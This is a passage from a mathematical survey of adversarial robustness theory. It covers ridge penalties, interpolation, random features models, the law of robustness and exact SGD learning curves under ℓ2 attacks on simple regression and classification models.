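Replacing r by ‖θ̂‖∗ gives the share for unrestricted attacks. For uncorrelated inputs of unit variance, an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 and weights with cosine 0.8 to the truth, the share is 23.6 percent under consistent attacks and 38.3 percent under unrestricted ones. With the true weights, the share under consistent attacks falls to zero, while the share under unrestricted attacks is still 38.3 percent. The robust error under consistent attacks equals the robust error under unrestricted attacks with the budget multiplied by r/‖θ̂‖∗, which is 0.6 for the weights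 with cosine 0.8.

Vilucchio and colleagues see this as a further argument for penalizing the dual norm, because ‖θ̂‖∗ bounds r from above. The argument is indirect, since the true weights can have a large dual norm and still have r = 0. A penalty on the dual norm therefore also shrinks the part of the weights that consistent attacks cannot exploit.

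## Why stopping short of a perfect fit can improve robustness

A ridge penalty usually helps by keeping a model from fitting noise. *Interpolation can hurt robust generalization even when there is no noise* (Donhauser, Ţifrea and colleagues, 2021) shows that a positive penalty can also lower a linear model's adversarial risk when the data are noise-free and have more dimensions than samples. In the same setting, with uncorrelated inputs, any positive penalty raises the standard risk above that of the exact fit with the smallest norm. The exact fit's higher adversarial risk is a case of robust overfitting, which researchers first observed in image networks. Earlier explanations had focused on noise. For example, *How Benign is Benign Overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2021) identifies label noise as one cause of adversarial vulnerability.

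### Attacks that cannot change the correct answer

Donhauser and colleagues use standard Gaussian inputs and a true weight vector θ₀ of length 1. The output is exactly ⟨x, θ₀⟩ in regression and its sign in classification. At test time, the attacker may add any Δ with

‖Δ‖ ≤ ε_test and ⟨Δ, θ₀⟩ = 0.

These are the consistent attacks described earlier, which do not change the true output or label. The main results use ℓ2 attacks for regression and ℓ∞ attacks for classification.

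Under such attacks, the true weights θ₀ have zero standard risk and zero adversarial risk, so the two objectives do not conflict. Any remaining error comes from having too few samples to find θ₀.

### The limiting risk of ridge regression

In regression, the learner trains without attacks and minimizes

(1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − ⟨xᵢ, θ⟩)² + λ‖θ‖₂².

As λ goes to zero with δ < 1, the solution approaches the smallest exact fit. Donhauser and colleagues avoid adversarial training here because unrestricted attacks would act as a second penalty on the weights, while consistent attacks would reveal the direction of θ₀ to the learner.

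Their theorem gives the limit

adversarial risk → R + ε_test²·P + 2√(2/π) · ε_test · √(R·P),

where R is the standard risk and P is the squared length of the part of the trained weights orthogonal to θ₀. This is the Gaussian risk formula from before, except that the attacker can exploit only the orthogonal part. The theorem expresses both quantities through a function m from random matrix theory, the Stieltjes transform of the Marchenko–Pastur law, which describes the eigenvalues of a random covariance matrix. Without noise, R = λ²m′(−λ) and P = R − λ²m(−λ)².

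These expressions become simpler in terms of a = 1 − λm(−λ), the component of the trained weights along θ₀:

R = (1 − a)² / (1 − a²/δ), P = a²R/δ, λ = (1 − a)(1 − a/δ)/a.

For δ < 1, a falls from δ to 0 as the penalty grows. The standard risk splits into an error along the true direction, (1 − a)², and the orthogonal error P. With four dimensions per sample (δ = 0.25) and a test budget of 0.4, the formulas give:

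| Penalty λ | Error along θ₀ | Orthogonal error P | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (exact fit) | 0.563 | 0.188 | 0.750 | 1.019 |
| 1 | 0.655 | 0.112 | 0.766 | 0.971 |
| 3.5 | 0.766 | 0.051 | 0.817 | 0.955 |
| 10 | 0.869 | 0.016 | 0.885 | 0.964 |
| Infinite (always predict zero) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The standard risk weights both errors equally and is lowest at λ near zero, while the adversarial risk weights the orthogonal error more heavily and is lowest at about λ = 3.6.

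### Why a small penalty costs so little

Without noise, the smallest exact fit is the projection of θ₀ onto the space spanned by the training inputs, so the difference between that fit and θ₀ is perpendicular to the space. A ridge penalty shrinks the weights but keeps them inside the space. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance to θ₀ therefore grows only by the square of the change in the weights, while the orthogonal error falls in proportion to the change. For a small enough penalty, the orthogonal error falls by more than the squared distance grows.

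Donhauser and colleagues say that a positive penalty is best when the attack is strong enough. By this argument, any positive attack budget is strong enough in the limit when δ < 1, although the penalty helps very little if the attack is weak. With more samples than dimensions, noise-free data determine θ₀ exactly, and a penalty only does harm.

At δ = 0.5 and the same test budget, the best penalty lowers the adversarial risk only modestly, from 0.766 to 0.746. At δ = 0.125, it lowers the risk from 1.090 to 0.999, but always predicting zero already gives a risk of 1. Once ε_test exceeds about 1.25√δ, no ridge solution does better than predicting zero. The larger gains at high d/n therefore come mostly from shrinking the predictions toward zero, which helps because the exact fit does worse than predicting zero.

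The penalty helps more when there is noise. With noise variance 0.2 and δ = 0.25, the best penalty for each objective lowers the standard risk from 0.817 to 0.800 and the adversarial risk from 1.148 to 0.977, both measured against the noise-free output. In simulations with 1,000 samples, Donhauser and colleagues found risks close to the limiting curves, with and without noise.

### Classification under ℓ∞ attacks

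In classification, the learner minimizes the average worst-case logistic loss plus λ‖θ‖₂². As λ goes to zero on robustly separable data, the direction of the weights approaches that of the robust maximum-margin solution. Gradient descent without a penalty approaches the same direction. Donhauser and colleagues consider a sparse true parameter vector, θ₀ = (1, 0, …, 0), so only the first input coordinate determines the label.

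The theorem uses the convex Gaussian min-max theorem and assumes a budget of order 1/√d. It gives limits for every λ > 0 and for the maximum-margin solution. Robust accuracy follows the same formula as in the block feature model and depends only on the cosine between the trained and true weights and on how far the attack can shift the score, measured in standard deviations. This shift is ε_test times the ℓ1 norm of the trained weights' component orthogonal to θ₀, divided by the ℓ2 norm of the full trained weight vector. It is therefore large when the weights are dense.

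The main simulations use 1,000 samples, 8,000 dimensions and a budget of 0.1 in training and testing. For these values, the limiting equations give:

| | Maximum margin (λ near 0) | Very strong penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine with the true weights | 0.975 | 0.999 |
| Irrelevant coordinates with nonzero weight | about 500 | about 13 |
| Standard error rate | 7% | 2% |
| Robust error rate | 30% | 2% |

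The penalty matters far more in classification than in regression, and it also improves standard accuracy. In simulations, Donhauser and colleagues likewise found that lowering λ too far substantially raised both standard and robust error. Both errors kept rising well after the classifier fit every attacked training point, as it moved toward the maximum margin.

An unrestricted attack of size 0.1 pushes about 8 percent of the training points across the true boundary, which is a form of label noise. When Donhauser and colleagues trained instead with consistent attacks, which leave every label correct, the robust error was similar and the penalty still helped, so this noise does not explain the penalty's benefit.

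### Average margins and minimum margins

Donhauser and colleagues conjecture that the penalty helps by making the weights sparser. A strong penalty keeps the weights small, where the logistic loss is almost linear. Training then maximizes the average margin under attack, and the solution is again the average of yᵢxᵢ, soft-thresholded at the training budget. In the example, the relevant coordinate of this average is about 0.8 and the others are noise with a standard deviation of 0.03, so a threshold of 0.1 removes nearly all the noise.

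With a weak penalty, the weights grow and the points with the smallest margins dominate the loss, so the classifier has to raise the margin of every training point. In high dimensions the inputs are nearly orthogonal, so raising the margins of many points requires putting weight on many irrelevant coordinates.

The true classifier has a small minimum margin. Among 1,000 Gaussian points, the closest typically lies about 0.001 from the true boundary, while the maximum-margin classifier achieves a robust margin of about 0.26 on every point. Maximizing the minimum margin therefore leads away from the true classifier. The simulations support this account, since the ratio of the ℓ1 norm to the ℓ2 norm rose together with the robust error as λ fell, but Donhauser and colleagues do not prove that sparsity is the cause.

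Choosing a sparse truth favors this mechanism, because soft-thresholding works well when most true weights are zero. The attack norm also matters, since the penalty brought almost no benefit when Donhauser and colleagues trained with ℓ2 attacks. At eight dimensions per sample, the cosine with the true weights is about 0.28 for the ℓ2 maximum-margin classifier and 0.27 under a very strong penalty, so there is little for the penalty to improve. Without attacks in training, the robust error under ℓ∞ attacks was high for d > n even with the best λ, so the penalty could not replace adversarial training.

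### Early stopping and wrong labels

Early stopping can replace the penalty. When Donhauser and colleagues ran gradient descent on the unpenalized adversarial loss for 500,000 steps, both standard and robust error were significantly lower at an intermediate step than near the end. Early in training the weights are still small, so all training points have a similar influence on them, as they do under a strong penalty.

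Donhauser and colleagues leave a proof for noise-free data to future work, but for regression the projection argument already gives one. Gradient descent started from zero also stays inside the space spanned by the training inputs, so stopping slightly early raises the standard risk much less than it lowers the orthogonal error. Scetbon and Dohmatob's paper on early stopping proves that, with unlimited data and unrestricted ℓ2 attacks, stopping at time t gives the same adversarial risk, up to a constant factor, as a ridge penalty proportional to 1/t. In this setting, stopping at the best time gives an adversarial risk at most 1.69 times the lowest possible, and reaches the optimum exactly when the inputs are isotropic.

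Wrong labels can also keep training away from the maximum-margin solution. Donhauser and colleagues flipped between 0 and 50 percent of the training labels in the setting with 8,000 dimensions, and moderate amounts of label noise lowered the robust error of the unpenalized classifier. With enough wrong labels, the data are no longer robustly separable, so the loss has a finite minimizer and training no longer drives the weights toward the maximum-margin direction. Unrestricted training attacks with a large budget had a similar effect. Donhauser and colleagues do not recommend adding wrong labels, since a well-chosen ridge penalty gave a lower robust error at every noise level they tried.

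### Which exact fits are fragile

These theorems concern only two solutions, the smallest exact fit in regression and the robust maximum-ℓ2-margin classifier, so they do not imply that every model that fits its training data is fragile. Without noise, the true weights also fit the data perfectly and have zero risk under consistent attacks. If those weights are sparse enough, a learner can find them by choosing the exact fit with the smallest ℓ1 norm, a standard result in compressed sensing.

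*The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues, 2024) compared classifiers that differ only in how they separate the training data. Gradient descent favors a small ℓ2 norm. Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, favors a small ℓ1 norm, as does gradient descent on a "diagonal network," a linear model that writes each weight as a difference of two squares. When the true weights and inputs were dense, all three methods had similar gaps between training and test accuracy without attacks. Under ℓ∞ attacks with few samples, ordinary gradient descent had a gap in robust accuracy over 20 percentage points larger than the other methods. The advantage of a small ℓ1 norm disappeared when the true weights were dense and the inputs sparse. It also disappears at the largest attack budget that allows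 separation, where all the maximum-margin solutions are the same.

Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, study two classes with opposite means and a small share of wrong labels. They prove that an adversarially trained classifier can fit all the labels, including the wrong ones, and still have nearly optimal standard and adversarial risk under moderate attacks. Their theorem requires d to grow faster than n², and the distance between the class means to grow faster than d^(1/4). Neither condition holds in the proportional limit with a fixed signal strength.

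Noise can do much more damage in regression. *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) considers cases where the smallest exact fit has nearly optimal standard risk although it fits noise, and proves that its adversarial risk still explodes. The paper attributes this to the noise and finds the noise-free solution robust. This is compatible with the results of Donhauser and colleagues. Without noise, the smallest exact fit is never longer than θ₀, so its adversarial risk is at most (1 + ε_test)² and does not explode, though a penalty can still lower it.

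The result from *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* mentioned earlier covers every nonparametric regression estimator that fits its training data too closely. For these estimators, more training data can make robustness worse, because the fitted function has to pass close to a larger number of noisy points. Estimators that follow the data only loosely still achieve the optimal rate.

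## Random features: how overparameterization affects robust error

A linear model has exactly one weight per input coordinate, so adding parameters requires changing the task. A random features model applies N fixed random functions to the input and trains only the weights that combine their outputs. N can therefore vary while the input dimension d and the number of samples n stay fixed, and the ratio N/n measures overparameterization.

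Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, derived the exact adversarial risk of such a model. The data are the same as in the linear regression theorem, with noise variance σ² and a true weight vector θ₀ of length 1. The model is

f(x) = Σⱼ aⱼ φ(⟨wⱼ, x⟩), with φ(z) = max(z, 0) − 1/√(2π).

Each wⱼ is a fixed random unit vector, and training chooses only the output weights a. The function φ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), shifted so that its average over Gaussian inputs is zero. The model is a two-layer network with an untrained first layer. The attacker perturbs the original input x by at most ε in ℓ2 norm, with the same ε in training and testing. Training minimizes the worst-case squared loss without a penalty on the weights.

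### The proof in four steps

The first step is to find the worst perturbation, which has no exact closed form here because φ is nonlinear. But φ has only two linear pieces, and an attack of fixed length ε barely changes ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ for most features. Few features cross from one piece to the other, and their total effect vanishes as long as no output weight is too large. The model then behaves as if it were linear around each input, and the attack increases the absolute residual by

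ε · ‖Σ aⱼwⱼ‖₂, summed over the features with ⟨wⱼ, x⟩ > 0.

Hassani and Javanmard bound the error of this approximation by a term of order log d / d^(1/6). The bound shrinks very slowly as d grows, but their simulations match the theory closely at d = 100.

About half of the features are active at any input, and a different half at each one, so the attack could do more damage at some training points than at others. The second step shows that this variation disappears in high dimensions. For all but a vanishing share of the training points, the norm is close to the same number h. Let W be the matrix with rows wⱼ and let θ = ½Wᵀa. The expression for h then simplifies in the limit to

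h² = ‖θ‖₂² + ¼‖a‖₂².

The third step replaces the nonlinear features with Gaussian ones. For Gaussian inputs, φ(z) splits into a linear part ½z and a remainder that is uncorrelated with z and has standard deviation √(1/4 − 1/(2π)), or about 0.30. Random directions in high dimensions are nearly orthogonal, so the remainders of different features are nearly uncorrelated. Gaussian equivalence means that replacing these remainders with independent Gaussian noise leaves the limiting errors unchanged. The feature vector becomes ½Wx + 0.30u, where u is the noise, and θ holds the weights of the model's linear part. Hong Hu and Yue Lu had proved this equivalence only for a smooth, odd φ and a loss without an attack term, so Hassani and Javanmard had to extend the proof.

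The standard risk is now

s² = σ² + ‖θ − θ₀‖₂² + 0.091‖a‖₂²,

and the adversarial risk is s² + ε²h² + 2√(2/π)·ε·s·h, the formula for linear regression with h in place of the length of the weights. The nonlinear part of the model cannot help predict a linear output, so it acts as noise on fresh data. It also gives the attacker more to exploit.

If the features are Gaussian, we can apply the convex Gaussian min-max theorem in the last step. The calculation is longer than for linear regression because the features are correlated and the attack term gives unequal weights to the entries of *a*.

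### What the theorem takes and gives

The theorem takes N/d, n/d, the noise variance and a positive budget ε as inputs. These define a convex-concave problem in five scalars, whose solution gives the limit of the adversarial risk.

The theorem uses the lowest standard risk that N features allow with unlimited data. With N = d, the features miss 45 percent of the signal variance. This share falls to 14 percent at N = 3d and to 1 percent at N = 30d. This benefit of adding features has to be weighed against the effect of fitting noise.

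### The risk curves

In the main example of Hassani and Javanmard, d = 100, n = 300 and σ² = 0.5. Without an attack, the risk peaks at N/n = 1 and then falls to its lowest value at very large N/n. This is the double descent that Song Mei and Andrea Montanari derived earlier for ordinary training.

Attacks change how the risk depends on N/n. With three samples per dimension, no noise and an attack budget ε of up to 0.5, the adversarial risk is lowest at a finite N/n above 1 and rises as N/n increases further. With noise variance σ² = 0.5, this happens only for ε up to about 0.05. The peak in the risk also moves to higher N/n as ε grows, as it does in linear regression.

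With more samples per dimension, the best model can have fewer features (N) than samples (n). For ε = 0.1 and one of the plotted noise levels, the lowest adversarial risk occurs below N/n = 1 once there are at least ten samples per dimension. At that point, a model with N = n/2 has at least five features per input dimension, enough to represent most of the signal.

When ε is at least 1, the risk rises with N/n to a peak and then falls, but it never drops below 1 + σ², the risk of always predicting zero. Hassani and Javanmard call this somewhat surprising, since training could have set all the weights to zero.

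### Why very wide models stop learning the signal

The formulas for s and h show why more features can increase robust error. A model with many more features than samples can fit every training point through the nonlinear remainders alone. The output weights this requires have ‖a‖₂² of order n/N, so their contribution to h² vanishes as N grows. Fitting the same points through the linear part contributes ‖θ‖₂² to h², however many features there are. Adversarial training therefore moves the fit from the linear part, the only part that predicts new outputs, to the nonlinear part.

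For a wide model, the resulting θ is roughly the solution of ridge regression on the original inputs, with a penalty of 0.36·(N/n)·‖θ‖₂² added to the mean squared error. Without an attack, training prefers small output weights a instead, and the same calculation gives a penalty of only 0.36·(d/n)·‖θ‖₂². In the main example this is 0.12, close to the best ridge penalty of 0.17. The Gaussian model gives these standard risks for n/d = 3 and σ² = 0.5:

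| N/n | Ordinary training | Adversarial training, limit of small ε |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1.15 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 1.46 |
| Infinite | 0.69 | 1.50 |

In the last row, the adversarially trained model fits all its training data and predicts zero everywhere else. This limit is the same for every positive ε, because the lowest possible training loss goes to zero, which forces h to zero. Even a tiny ε changes which exact fit has the lowest loss, so the exact minimizer jumps at ε = 0. Hassani and Javanmard's curve for ε close to zero follows ordinary training and does not show the jump.

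### How much of the harm comes from missing regularization

Over a range of large budgets, the best predictor is zero, but training does not return it. With n/d = 3 and σ² = 0.5, no random features model could beat the zero predictor, even with unlimited data, once ε exceeds about 0.85 at N/n = 1 or 1.01 at N/n = 10. Training returns zero weights only once ε reaches about 1.24 at N/n = 1 or 2.65 at N/n = 10, which follows from setting the derivative of the training loss to zero at a = 0. Between these values, the model fits chance correlations between the features and the outputs, and there are more of these when there are more features. A strong enough ridge penalty would bring the risk back down to 1 + σ², the risk of the zero predictor, so the excess is due to missing regularization. However, regularization could not make the model useful at these budgets.

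Regularization matters more at small budgets. In the main example with ε = 0.1, as N/n goes to infinity, the model's adversarial risk tends to 1.5 under adversarial training but 0.82 under ordinary training, because ordinary training keeps most of the signal in θ. So in this case width is harmful only in combination with the unpenalized adversarial loss. A ridge penalty on *a* would again discourage fitting through the nonlinear part and should prevent most of the damage.

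Hassani and Javanmard use the same budget for training and testing, and they do not tune a penalty. Their proof adds a small ridge term for technical reasons and then lets it go to zero. The "curse" in their title is therefore a property of one training method, and their theorem does not show that the best wide model is less robust than the best narrow one.

### The law of robustness

A well-known theorem seems to say the opposite, that robustness requires many parameters. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, study models by their Lipschitz constant, the largest rate at which the output can change as the input moves. They scale inputs to have length about 1. If a model with p parameters has a mean squared training error at least η below the noise variance σ², then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

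(η/σ) · √(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. Fitting n noisy points takes only about n parameters, but fitting them with a bounded slope takes about nd.

The proof first bounds the chance that a single function with Lipschitz constant L fits n noisy outputs. This chance is at most about exp(−nd/L²), because in high dimensions such a function takes nearly the same value at almost all inputs. A class with p parameters behaves like a finite collection of roughly exp(p) functions, so one of them can fit the data only if p is at least of order nd/L². The argument requires that the parameters are not extremely large and that smooth functions concentrate in this way on the inputs (isoperimetry), as they do for Gaussian vectors or points on a sphere.

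For inputs of length √d, as in the random features model, the same bound on the slope becomes √(n/N). The adversarially trained model achieves this rate, at least for its typical slope h. In the small-ε limit in the table above, h falls from 0.61 at N/n = 10 to 0.20 at N/n = 100. More features allow a smoother exact fit, consistent with the law, but the risk on fresh data rises from 1.24 to 1.46 over the same range.

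The two results are compatible because the law is about the smoothness of models that fit noisy training data, and a smooth fit can still predict badly. Bubeck and Sellke construct such a fit to show that their bound is nearly tight. Their function has a smooth bump of height yᵢ at each training input and is zero elsewhere. With n(d + 1) parameters, it fits every point and has a bounded slope. But random points on a high-dimensional unit sphere are about 1.4 apart and the bumps have radius 1, so the function is zero at almost every new input.

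The law also does not apply to a model that does not fit the noise. For example, the zero predictor has zero slope and needs no parameters. Hassani and Javanmard make this point, arguing that a robust model may have to give up an exact fit. Bubeck and Sellke note that early stopping could avoid the law's conclusion, and they call the relation between smooth fits and robust test error an open problem.

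They also offer an estimate for practice, which they describe as highly speculative. They suggest that good robust models for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million images, would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 to 1 billion in the robustly trained networks of the time. The estimate assumes that such models have to fit their data below the noise level.

### Necessary but not sufficient

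*A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) allows any data distribution on a bounded set. Its lower bound on the Lipschitz constant of neural networks is √(n/p), without the factor d in the original law. The paper also proves that any function that fits the data has a Lipschitz constant of at least order n^(1/d), however many parameters it has. No model can therefore fit noisy data smoothly if n grows faster than exponentially in d.

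Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, ask whether enough parameters guarantee robustness under ordinary training. They measure sensitivity by the length of the input times the model's slope at a new test point, and call a model robust if its sensitivity stays bounded. For random features fitted to noisy outputs, they prove that sensitivity grows at least like n^(1/6) however many features there are, provided that N is much larger than n and d and that n grows more slowly than d^(3/2). The theorem also requires φ to have a nonzero average slope, as ReLU does. In this setting, the universal law's lower bound on sensitivity can go to zero even though the model is not robust.

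Their measure is strict because it allows attacks whose size is proportional to the input's norm, which is √d here, while ε stays constant in the theory of Hassani and Javanmard. Even the true linear predictor has a sensitivity of about √d, so any model that learns a linear signal fails the test.

Bombari and colleagues also study the neural tangent model, which approximates a two-layer network by linearizing it in its first-layer weights around their initial values. If φ is an even function, such as z², the sensitivity of this model is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor, so it reaches the law's bound. But with an even φ, the model makes the same prediction for x and −x, so it cannot learn any part of a linear signal. On such data, it would again be robust but not accurate.

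More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, address the open problem directly. For a model with Lipschitz constant L and attacks of size ε, they show that the adversarial risk exceeds the worst-case training loss by at least

σ² − (√(training error) + Lε)².

With σ² = 0.25, an exact fit and Lε = 0.2, the gap is at least 0.21. The bound holds because no model has a risk below σ² on fresh data, and an attack can raise a smooth model's training loss only a little. The smoother the exact fit, the larger the guaranteed gap. Low worst-case training loss can therefore be misleading, but the bound does not determine how high the test error is.

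### Counting only consistent attacks

In classification, the effect of extra features depends on which errors one counts. The consistent attacks described earlier change the model's prediction but leave the true score unchanged. In their paper on these attacks, Vilucchio and colleagues extend them to a model with hidden variables. A vector z with d Gaussian coordinates determines the label through a linear score. The learner sees p features x = Fz + u, where F is a fixed matrix and u is noise, and the attacker perturbs z. By Gaussian equivalence, this model stands in for a random features model with p features.

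They compare the usual robust error with two measures that allow only consistent attacks. The consistent robust error counts every point the model gets wrong under such an attack, and the consistent boundary error counts only those of them it labels correctly without the attack.

The ridge penalty and the training budget are tuned for each setting. As p/n grows over the plotted range, the robust error and the consistent boundary error stay nearly constant or rise slightly, while the consistent robust error falls, and falls faster with more data. The consistent robust error is the sum of the ordinary error and the consistent boundary error, so the extra features reduce the ordinary error by more than they increase the consistent boundary error. The small effect on robust error suggests that tuning removes much of the harm from overparameterization, although the task and the attacks differ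 from those in the regression theorem.

At extreme overparameterization, the trends reverse. Vilucchio and colleagues prove that, for ℓ2 attacks and the logistic loss, the consistent robust error eventually rises with p/n and the consistent boundary error falls. In this limit, the classifier's correlation with the true score goes to zero, so its predictions approach random guessing. The boundary error falls partly because fewer points are classified correctly before the attack, so it is a poor measure of quality on its own.

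Random features of two image data sets, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, showed similar patterns. The boundary error rose with the number of features, while the consistent robust error rose or fell depending on the amount of data. A two-layer ReLU network trained on the synthetic data reproduced all three trends as p grew from 1,000 to 16,000. But that experiment varied the number of observed features and kept the network at 256 hidden units, so it does not test the effect of width.

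The hidden-variable model also simplifies the attack by keeping the noise u fixed when the attacker changes z. In a real random features model, the nonlinear remainders change with the input. Hassani and Javanmard capture this effect in the term ¼‖a‖₂², because they work out the attack before replacing the features. Equivalent ordinary errors therefore do not guarantee that the two models are equally vulnerable.

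### When Gaussian equivalence fails

Both theories assume that the number of samples, the number of features and the input dimension grow in proportion. *When does Gaussian equivalence fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead studies random features when the numbers of samples and features grow like the square of the input dimension. It shows that the Gaussian model predicts the wrong error in this regime if the output depends on only a few directions of the input and the training or test loss is not quadratic.

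With about d² samples, the model has enough data to learn quadratic functions of the input. If the output depends on a single Gaussian score S = ⟨x, θ₀⟩, the trained prediction can contain a multiple of S² − 1. This term is not Gaussian, and it does not average out because it depends on only one direction. The Gaussian replacement therefore has the right means and covariances but the wrong distribution. The predicted errors remain correct if the training and test losses are both quadratic, since a squared loss depends only on means and covariances. They can be wrong for the hinge loss or the share of wrong labels, which depend on the whole distribution.

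If the output is instead a quadratic function spread over many directions, the prediction is again close to Gaussian and the equivalence holds. For outputs that depend on a few directions, Wen and colleagues keep the score S and the term S² − 1 unchanged and replace the rest of the features with Gaussian variables. They prove that this conditional Gaussian model gives the correct training and test errors for a broad class of losses, and the convex Gaussian min-max theorem still applies to it.

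Their theorem does not cover adversarial training. The adversarial loss in regression, (|e| + εh)², is not quadratic because it contains the absolute residual |e|. So even for regression, we cannot assume that the Gaussian formulas hold when n is of order d².

It is unclear which regime describes real data. MNIST has 60,000 training images with 784 pixels each, so n is about 77 times d but only a tenth of d². However, Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates that these images have only slightly more than ten effective dimensions. If d is the effective dimension, n is far larger than d².

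## Exact learning curves under stochastic gradient descent

The formulas so far mostly describe the weights that minimize a training loss, regardless of the algorithm used to find them. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights a little after each sample and may stop well before it reaches a minimum. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) derives exact learning curves for SGD under ℓ2 attacks when every step uses a fresh sample. The number of steps grows in proportion to d, and time t is the number of steps divided by d. Since each step uses one new sample, t is also the number of samples per dimension seen so far.

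### One update

At each step, SGD draws a point, computes the worst attack on it and takes an ordinary gradient step on the attacked point. For regression with loss ½(|e| + ε‖θ‖₂)², where e is the residual and ε the training budget, the update is

θ ← θ + (γ/d) · (|e| + ε‖θ‖₂) · (sign(e)·x − ε·θ/‖θ‖₂).

Ordinary SGD would add (γ/d)·e·x to the weights. The attack makes the step larger, because the attacked residual is larger, and adds a pull toward zero. In the two-dimensional example from the start, with θ = (3, −4), x = (2, 1), e = 1 and ε = 0.3, ordinary SGD moves the weights in proportion to (2, 1). Adversarial SGD moves them in proportion to the attacked residual times the attacked input, which is 2.5 · (1.82, 1.24) = (4.55, 3.10).

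The step size is γ/d because an input has squared length of about d. One step then changes the prediction at the training point it uses by about γ times the residual, whatever the value of d. Collins-Woodfin, Paquette and colleagues (*Hitting the High-Dimensional Notes*, 2023) point out that with any other scaling, SGD would turn into pure noise or lose its randomness as d grows. Their theory covers ordinary training, and Sabelli's theory extends it.

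### From random steps to differential equations

Each step changes a sum such as ‖θ‖₂² by order 1/d. Over d steps, the random parts of these changes largely cancel while the systematic parts add up, so the sum follows a smooth curve.

Averaging the update over Gaussian data gives the systematic part. Let s² be the standard risk, k = √(2/π), and

q = ‖θ‖₂ / s,

the length of the weights divided by the root of the standard risk. The average step is then γ′/d times Σ(θ₀ − θ) − λ′θ, where

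γ′ = γ(1 + kεq) and λ′ = (ε² + kε/q) / (1 + kεq).

This is a gradient step for ridge regression with learning rate γ′ and penalty λ′, both of which change during training.

Sabelli's equations track two numbers for each principal direction j of the inputs: the average weight wⱼ and the average squared weight Nⱼ. With vⱼ as the variance of the inputs in that direction and A as the current adversarial risk, they are equivalent to

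dwⱼ/dt = γ′ · [vⱼθ₀ⱼ − (vⱼ + λ′)wⱼ]

dNⱼ/dt = 2γ′ · [vⱼθ₀ⱼwⱼ − (vⱼ + λ′)Nⱼ] + γ²vⱼA/d.

The last term is the noise from SGD using one point at a time. It is small in each direction but not in the sum over all d directions. The equations for different directions are coupled through q and A, which are functions of these same numbers. For isotropic inputs, two equations are enough, one for ⟨θ, θ₀⟩ and one for ‖θ‖₂².

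The main theorem states that over any fixed stretch of time, the adversarial risk of SGD stays within a constant times d^(−c) of the predicted curve, for any c below 1/2. The probability of a larger deviation falls faster than any power of 1/d. The theorem also covers classification with two Gaussian classes, where the equations also track the weights' components along the class means. The classes may have different covariances as long as these share their principal directions. In simulations of regression and logistic classification with 30 runs each, the runs clustered more tightly around the predicted curve as d increased.

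For the running example (isotropic inputs, V = σ = 1 and both budgets at 0.5), solving the equations from a starting point near zero gives these pairs of standard and adversarial risk. The last column repeats the earlier results for the exact minimizer of the adversarial training loss.

| Samples per dimension | SGD, γ = 0.1 | SGD, γ = 0.5 | Exact minimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.77, 1.98 | 1.54, 2.34 | 1.42, 2.31 |
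| 10 | 1.42, 1.87 | 1.44, 2.36 | 1.25, 1.84 |
| Unlimited | 1.25, 1.85 | 1.44, 2.36 | 1.23, 1.76 |

With the larger step size, SGD soon stops improving, and its adversarial risk ends above its starting value of 2. With the smaller step size, SGD learns more slowly but gets close to the minimizer's adversarial risk by ten samples per dimension. At two samples per dimension, its adversarial risk is lower than the minimizer's because its weight vector still has a small norm.

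### Equivalence with an adaptive ridge penalty

The ratio q determines both the effective learning rate and the effective penalty. With ε = 0.5, a ratio of q = 0.1 gives γ′ = 1.04γ and λ′ = 4.1, while q = 10 gives γ′ = 5γ and λ′ = 0.06. Adversarial training therefore acts like ordinary training with a strong ridge penalty when the weights are short compared with the error, and with a high learning rate and almost no penalty when they are long.

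SGD on ridge regression with this changing rate and penalty has exactly the same average step as adversarial SGD, but slightly less noise. The noise in adversarial SGD is proportional to the adversarial risk A, while the ridge version's noise has (2/π)ε²‖θ‖₂² in place of the term ε²‖θ‖₂² in A. In the running example with γ = 0.5, this makes the noise about 2 percent smaller once training has settled. Sabelli proves that over a fixed period, the two versions' standard risks and squared weight lengths differ by at most a constant times ε². The constant does not depend on d, but the proof requires both quantities to stay bounded and away from zero. In simulations with 800 dimensions, the two versions had nearly the same adversarial risk throughout training.

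Using the equivalence still requires knowing the attack, because the attack budget determines how the rate and the penalty change with q. A fixed ridge penalty would give a different path even if it ended at the same average weights.

In ordinary one-pass least squares, the risk alone is enough to describe training. Collins-Woodfin and Paquette (2023), in *High-dimensional limit of one-pass SGD on least squares*, showed that the risk follows a Volterra equation, in which its current value depends on a weighted sum of its past values. Adversarial training needs two such equations, one for the risk and one for ‖θ‖₂², which are coupled and nonlinear because q depends on both quantities.

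Sabelli also describes training by a stochastic differential equation, a random process in continuous time. Gu and Guo (2021) had already approximated adversarial training this way in *An SDE Framework for Adversarial Training, with Convergence and Robustness Analysis*, but their approximation relies on a learning rate that goes to zero. Sabelli's equation becomes exact as d grows, so it still holds at learning rates large enough to make training unstable.

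### Where training settles

If q converges, so do the effective rate and penalty, and the average weights approach the population ridge solution with penalty equal to the limit of λ′. This solution has the same form as the robust optimum of Xing and colleagues. Because q determines λ′, which determines the weights and hence q, the limiting q must satisfy a fixed-point equation.

For isotropic inputs with V = σ = 1, setting the derivatives to zero gives average weights of cθ₀ with c = 1/(1 + λ′), and

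‖θ‖₂² = c · (γ + (1 − γ)c) / (1 − γ/2).

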